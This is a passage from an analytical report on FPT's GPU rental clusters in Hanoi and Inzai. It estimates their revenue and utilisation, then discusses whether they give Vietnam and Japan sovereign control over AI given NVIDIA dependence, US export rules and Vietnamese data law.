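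Brokers have repeated the figure of 90% or more, but they don't appear to have measured it independently. The cluster could still be well used, which would fit the improvement in domestic profit, but the claim that outside customers pay for over 90% of the available GPU-hours remains unproven.

### What the clusters could earn

The following illustrative calculation uses the estimate of 1,016 GPUs at each site and FPT's list prices from May 2026, not figures from FPT's accounts.

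A year has 8,760 hours, so each site can offer about 8.9 million GPU-hours. At 90% utilisation, customers would rent about 8 million of them.

| Annual revenue | At 70% | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, H100 at $2.54 an hour | $15.8 million | $20.3 million | $21.5 million |
| Inzai, H200 at $6.60 an hour | $41.1 million | $52.9 million | $55.8 million |

The Inzai figures are probably too high, because customers who reserve many GPUs for months usually negotiate a discount. FPT also owns only 60% of the Japanese company. Together, the two clusters would earn about $57 million a year at list prices and 70% utilisation, but AI and cloud revenue grew by only $11 million in 2025. The service earned little at the start of that year and took time to fill, and discounts or internal use may also explain part of the gap.

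At 90% utilisation, the Hanoi cluster would take almost ten years to bring in the planned $200 million in revenue, before paying for electricity or staff. At 70%, it would take more than twelve. Cloud companies commonly spread the cost of servers over about five or six years. Over five years, $200 million comes to $40 million a year, about twice what the cluster would earn at 90% utilisation. The profit FPT reports is therefore hard to explain if it spent $200 million on equipment for these GPUs alone, unless its profit figure leaves out the cost of that equipment.

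The business looks better if FPT spent only what the servers probably cost, between $38 million and $64 million. If running the Hanoi site costs $5 million a year and prices stay constant, FPT would have about $77 million left to cover its equipment after five years at 90% utilisation. At 70%, it would have about $54 million, which might not even pay for the servers.

Falling prices would do more damage than that drop in utilisation. If the hourly price fell by 20% each year, the Hanoi site would have only about $43 million left after five years, even with 90% of its GPUs rented. The sceptics' point about ageing chips is therefore serious, and high utilisation would not disprove it, because FPT could keep the machines busy by charging less. But if customers still rent H100s at close to $2.54 an hour while newer chips are on sale, the old ones are holding their value better than sceptics expect.

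The rental business is too small to rescue FPT's outsourcing business if it succeeds or to ruin the group if it fails. FPT plans revenue of about $2.2 billion for 2026. Hanoi would contribute about 1% of that, and both sites together little more than 3% at list prices.

### Whether GPU customers also hire FPT's engineers

An outsourcing company has a particular reason to own GPUs if they help it sell engineering, or if its engineers bring in customers for them. Minh Quân argues that a company that sells only computing capacity competes on price, reliability and size, while one that also adapts and installs models can compete on how well it solves a client's problem.

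FPT appears to do some of both. It reports that the AI Factory has fine-tuned more than 70 models, and its strategy relies partly on open models such as Llama and Mistral, which FPT can run on its own machines. But customers can fine-tune models themselves in AI Studio, so the 70 models may not all have come from engineering contracts. Chimes AI, for example, rents computing, and Báo Đầu Tư mentions no engineering work by FPT.

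FPT has also not disclosed whether its large contracts with the materials manufacturer and the energy company involve the AI Factory. These clients may not need it, because FPT is working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose leading models run mainly in their own or their partners' data centres. A client could therefore pay FPT millions to install AI agents that don't use FPT's GPUs in Hanoi or Inzai.

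The AI Factory probably earns most of its income from renting GPUs, because token sales would bring in little. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, all 1.1 trillion tokens would have brought in only $1.1 million. The evidence so far suggests that FPT has two AI businesses, a small one renting computers and a much larger one selling engineers' work, with little proof that either depends on the other.

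### The disclosures that would settle it

FPT could resolve most of the disagreement by publishing the following figures for each site:

- Revenue and profit from the AI Factory, separate from consulting and ordinary cloud services, with the cost of equipment included.
- The amount spent so far, the number of GPUs in service, and the number of years over which FPT writes them off.
- The share of GPU-hours that outside customers pay for, excluding free credit and FPT's own use.
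- The average price per GPU-hour for each type of chip, and how long customers have committed to pay it.
- The share of AI Factory revenue from clients who also buy engineering, and how many of them FPT won through the service.

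## Whether it gives Vietnam and Japan control over their AI

FPT called the AI Factory a "sovereign cloud" in its first announcement, and NVIDIA promotes sovereign AI around the world. *Thailand and Vietnam Embrace Sovereign AI to Drive Economic Growth*, written by Salian for NVIDIA in December 2024, defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to develop and use AI with "domestic computing infrastructure, data and workforces". By that definition, Vietnam has sovereign AI once Vietnamese engineers process Vietnamese data on machines in Hanoi, wherever the machines come from. A stricter definition would require a country to be able to continue developing and using AI without any foreign supplier, and neither Vietnam nor Japan is close to meeting it.

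### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Hanoi | Inzai |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | Vietnam | Japan |
| Who operates the machines | FPT Smart Cloud | FPT Smart Cloud Japan, in which FPT holds 60% |
| Whose law applies to the data | Vietnam's | Japan's, though the parent company answers to Vietnam's |
| Who makes the chips and core software | NVIDIA, under US export rules | NVIDIA, under US export rules |
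| Who trains the models | Customers and FPT, often starting from foreign models | Customers and FPT, often starting from foreign models |

FPT runs its cloud with OpenStack and Kubernetes, which don't tie it to NVIDIA because anyone may use and change them. But most AI programs use NVIDIA's GPUs through CUDA, which NVIDIA owns and makes for its own chips. A company switching to another chipmaker would have to adapt and retest its programs as well as buy new servers.

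The models come from several countries. Chimes AI runs Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, and FPT also relies on the American Llama and the French Mistral. Under its October 2026 agreement with NAVER Cloud, FPT will offer its business customers the South Korean company's language model, HyperCLOVA X, according to Báo Đầu tư's *FPT lập liên minh chiến lược với doanh nghiệp AI Cloud* (2026). A Vietnamese bank could soon be running that model on American chips in Hanoi. The bank would control its data and decide what to use the model for, but it would have had no influence over how NAVER trained it.

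### The case for computing at home

The best argument for the AI Factory is that its customers would otherwise often use an American cloud company. A hospital in Hanoi, for example, might want to train a model on its patients' records. If it rents FPT's GPUs, the records stay in Vietnam and the engineers speak Vietnamese. If it uses an American company instead, US authorities may be able to demand the records under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American providers store abroad. FPT is harder for a US court to reach, although it also does business in the United States.

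Local machines would matter even more in a political crisis. An American cloud company could close the hospital's account within a day if Washington ordered it to. Washington could also stop sales of new chips to FPT, but the thousand or so H100s already in Hanoi would keep working. Without NVIDIA's updates and spare parts they would slowly become outdated, but the hospital would have several years to find an alternative. If it had started from an open model, it could also keep using its trained copy.

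FPT can fairly add that almost every country buys its AI chips from abroad. Even NVIDIA relies on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture its best chips. If sovereignty required a country to make its own chips, hardly any country would have it, and the word would be useless for comparing the choices governments face.

Bình argued in a speech on 20 June 2025 that Vietnam could not defend itself without mastering technology, above all AI (Trương, 2025). The speech, *Ra mắt Liên minh AI Âu Lạc*, launched an alliance of Vietnamese companies, universities and experts. In it, he described the fighting between Iran and Israel as a technological war. He wanted research institutes and universities to build a language model that Vietnam controls, and Vietnamese companies to use it. He thought Vietnam's greatest weakness was data, because good data is expensive, but hoped that many people working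 together could make up for the lack of money.

The speech was a call for support, and Bình did not suggest that the AI Factory had already achieved these aims. To show what richer competitors were spending, he mentioned the Japanese company SoftBank's plan to buy 10,000 GPUs, about ten times the estimate for FPT's Hanoi cluster. He also said NVIDIA's choice of Vietnam as a "second home" showed the country's technical strength. He did not discuss what would happen to Vietnam's defences if NVIDIA could no longer supply the country.

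### The proposals in Tokyo

On 9 November 2026, Bình proposed five areas of cooperation at a Vietnamese-Japanese forum in Tokyo, during an official visit by Vietnam's leader, Tô Lâm. The first was "sovereign, trusted" AI infrastructure that would connect the two countries' AI factories, data and skills on the principle that each side controls its own infrastructure and data, according to Báo Đầu tư's *FPT đề xuất 5 trụ cột đồng kiến tạo AI* (2026). The other four were using AI in industrial supply chains, training tens of thousands of Japanese-speaking engineers, setting up a joint fund, and working together on quantum computing.

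The Vietnamese verb in Bình's principle, *làm chủ*, can mean to own, to master or to be in charge of something. In Hanoi, FPT can claim all three for the daily running of the data centre, but it has mastered using NVIDIA's chips, not designing them. The principle fits less well in Inzai, because a Vietnamese company owns most of the business that operates the machines. If each country must control its own infrastructure, Japan would seem to need a larger share of that business.

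The Tokyo plan is still a proposal. According to GenK, Japan's economy ministry and its trade promotion agency, JETRO, helped organise the forum. That does not commit Japan to Bình's ideas. The two memorandums FPT and its partners exchanged there concern drones and the wider business of low-altitude flight, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *FPT đề xuất năm trụ cột hợp tác công nghệ chiến lược* (2026).

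### Data for Vietnamese models

FPT's most concrete contribution to local models is the Nemotron-Personas-Vietnam dataset, which it released with NVIDIA on 5 June 2026. It contained 900,000 synthetic personas, or short descriptions of invented people. Each record has 31 fields, including nine personas that describe different sides of the same person, so the dataset probably covered about 100,000 people. FPT and NVIDIA based the personas on official statistics about Vietnam's population, jobs and regions. They enlarged the dataset tenfold in October, according to GenK.

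Developers can use the personas to train and test models for Vietnamese users. For example, someone building a tax advice chatbot could have a language model write questions that a rice farmer in the Mekong Delta or a shopkeeper in Hanoi might ask, then check whether the chatbot can answer them. Real customer records would serve the same purpose, but they contain private information, and a new company doesn't have any records yet.

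FPT (2026) argues in its announcement of the dataset that sovereign AI must "reflect local language, culture, and economic realities". The dataset is free for commercial use, so FPT's competitors can also benefit from it. FPT ran field surveys, checked the results and provided GPUs. NVIDIA supplied the method and the software that generates the personas.

The dataset is useful material for training a Vietnamese model. Its invented personas can make training examples more varied, but they can't supply missing facts about Vietnamese law or medicine. They may also repeat mistakes about Vietnam made by the language model that helped write them. General models from abroad already write fluent Vietnamese, so a local model would have to do better on harder things, such as recent regulations or regional speech. FPT and NVIDIA published no test results with the dataset to show that it helps.

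In August 2026, NVIDIA vice president Vikram Rao offered to help Vietnam develop language models under local control, starting from open models and using NVIDIA's tools, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Building AI capabilities tailored to Vietnam's needs* (2026). Vietnam Investment Review's *Nvidia proposes areas of strategic cooperation with Vietnam* (2026) describes the planned model as "Vietnamese-owned". Even if Vietnam owned the model completely, it could still need NVIDIA's chips to run it efficiently.

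### Dependence on one American supplier

No named scholar or official seems to have argued publicly that FPT's service fails to give Vietnam or Japan control, though the argument is easy to make. NVIDIA supplies the GPUs in both clusters, the software used to program them, the newer B300s and much of the method behind the Vietnamese dataset. Each new use of these products makes it more expensive to switch to another supplier. NVIDIA also sells more chips when more countries want their own data centres, so it has a commercial interest in a definition of sovereignty that does not mention who makes the chips.

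This dependence is more serious given Bình's argument about defence. A country needs its military technology most during a conflict, which is also when a foreign government is most likely to restrict supplies. FPT's existing chips would keep working for a while, but Vietnam could not quickly replace those that failed or add more. The same risk may be acceptable to a company that only wants to keep its customer records in its own country.

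### How US export rules treat Vietnam

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups for export control. Vietnam has long been in group D:1, for national security concerns. In October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement for chips as powerful as the H100 to most countries in that group. FPT's first machines arrived in Vietnam in 2024, presumably under such a licence.

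In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. It would have left Japan and 17 other allies almost unrestricted, while limiting the number of advanced chips that most other countries, including Vietnam, could buy. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply.

In June 2026, Vietnam was still asking Washington to remove it from groups D:1 and D:3, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Nguyễn Văn Thắng met American trade, diplomatic and commerce officials in August. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, agreed to closer dialogue on AI and digital infrastructure, according to Vietnam News' *Deputy PM meets with senior US officials* (2026). It is unclear whether Washington has since removed Vietnam from either group.

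On 19 November 2026, a new US rule restored the earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Vietnam is still in D:1, FPT's suppliers need a US licence to send more advanced GPUs to Hanoi. The US may grant it, but the timing of FPT's expansion then depends partly on officials in Washington.

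The rule also adds licence requirements for five other countries, including Malaysia, where FPT has listed AI infrastructure. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States, but FPT isn't one of them, so it can't avoid the problem by putting its next chips in Malaysia instead of Vietnam.

The rule will also require a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop such companies from avoiding the existing restrictions by renting chips abroad. This requirement takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

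This restriction depends on who uses a data centre, so it could affect Inzai as well as Hanoi. FPT may have to check who ultimately owns its customers and turn some away, even where Vietnamese or Japanese law would allow it to serve them. Chimes AI's use of a Chinese model is a different matter, because the company is Taiwanese.

On 23 November, the US barred Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, from buying advanced chips without a licence, according to Báo Tin tức và Dân tộc's *Mỹ đưa công ty Singapore vào danh sách kiểm soát xuất khẩu* (2026). Megaspeed is accused of involvement in diverting AI chips to China. Nothing suggests that FPT has done the same, but the case shows that Washington can cut off an individual foreign cloud company as well as a whole country.

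### Whether Japan controls the site in Inzai

Japan still depends on NVIDIA, but it is much less likely than Vietnam to lose its supply of chips suddenly. It is a close US ally and is not in any of the groups to which the November rule restored licence requirements.

Ownership is the weaker point for Japan, because FPT's 60% share normally allows it to choose the management of FPT Smart Cloud Japan. SBI and Sumitomo hold the other 40% between them, so together they could block a merger or a change to the company's articles, which usually needs two-thirds of the votes under Japanese company law. Neither could do so alone, and these votes would not normally cover everyday decisions about who may log in to the servers.

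Those everyday decisions matter because most of FPT's staff for Japan work outside the country. If an engineer in Vietnam opens a file stored in Inzai, the file has in effect left Japan. Japan's privacy law restricts giving personal data to third parties abroad, so clients need to know who has access.

A Japanese manufacturer may not mind that the operator is foreign if the service is good and its files are safe, but a ministry handling defence data probably would. The ministry could choose a Japanese-owned operator such as Sakura Internet or SoftBank, but these companies also use NVIDIA's chips, so Japan would still depend on American hardware.

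### The Vietnamese state's part

Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police, also runs the National Data Center and regulates companies that handle data. In 2026, it certified FPT to offer data intermediary services under the Data Law, according to Vietnam News' *FPT posts 18.1% rise in pre-tax profit in H1 2026* (2026). A data intermediary arranges for one organisation to share data with another or sell it to them, and FPT can offer this service to businesses and government agencies. The certificate is separate from GPU rental, and there is no evidence that it gives the ministry access to files in the AI Factory.

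The ministry is also connected with FPT Telecom, which sells internet connections and other telecoms services but doesn't run the AI Factory. The state already held the controlling stake in FPT Telecom through its investment company, SCIC, before responsibility for the shares passed to the ministry on 16 July 2025. *Về Bộ Công an, FPT Telecom có 2 quý liên tiếp* (Yên Chi, 2026) reports that the ministry handed that responsibility to its own technology company, GTINX, in October 2026.

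FPT still owns a large minority stake in FPT Telecom, but since 2026 it has not counted FPT Telecom's revenue as its own. A company normally includes all the revenue of a business it controls, but only its share of the profit from one it influences without controlling. The change affects comparisons of FPT's results over time, because FPT Telecom's revenue was VND16,691 billion (about $635 million) in the first nine months of 2026.

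Vietnamese law gives the authorities some power over data that FPT holds. The Data Law, in force since July 2025, requires organisations to provide data when a competent state agency requests it in an emergency, a disaster or a case involving terrorism, riots or a threat to national security. The agency does not need the consent of the people concerned. There is no evidence that any agency has used this power to obtain AI Factory customers' data. It is unclear whether an order to FPT in Hanoi could reach files that its Japanese subsidiary holds under Japanese law.

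Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Law, in force since January 2026, generally requires companies that send personal data out of the country to assess the risks and file the assessment with the Ministry of Public Security. A customer can avoid this work by keeping its data in Hanoi, which gives FPT an advantage over foreign clouds. The AI Law, in force since March 2026, places most duties on those who develop, supply or use AI systems. FPT probably has few duties under it when it only rents out GPUs, and more when it supplies a finished application such as AI EOS.

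### What would decide the matter

FPT's next large order of chips for Hanoi will be a good test of supply. If the US grants licences quickly or removes Vietnam from D:1, dependence on NVIDIA may remain a manageable business risk. If licences take a year or limit who may use the chips, Vietnam will own a cluster that it can't renew when it wants to. It would also be a sign of restricted supply if FPT installed its B300s in Japan because it could not get them into Vietnam.

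Control over data depends heavily on contracts, which customers rarely publish. A good contract would state which employees may open the client's files and from which countries, who holds the encryption keys, and whether FPT must tell the client about government requests for data. Clients with sensitive files could also ask for confidential computing, a feature of the H100 and H200 that uses encryption to keep the operator from reading data while the chip processes it. For a Japanese company, these terms may matter more than FPT's 60% share.

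The value of local models will become clear only when people use them for real work. Vietnam's draft AI strategy, as Tuoi Tre News describes it, calls for eight Vietnamese-language models and a national platform for evaluating them by 2030. The platform could compare a model trained in Hanoi with the best foreign ones on Vietnamese contracts, medical notes or court decisions. If hospitals and ministries then chose the local model for its results, and could keep running it without foreign suppliers' permission, Vietnam would have a kind of control it could not get by renting AI from abroad.
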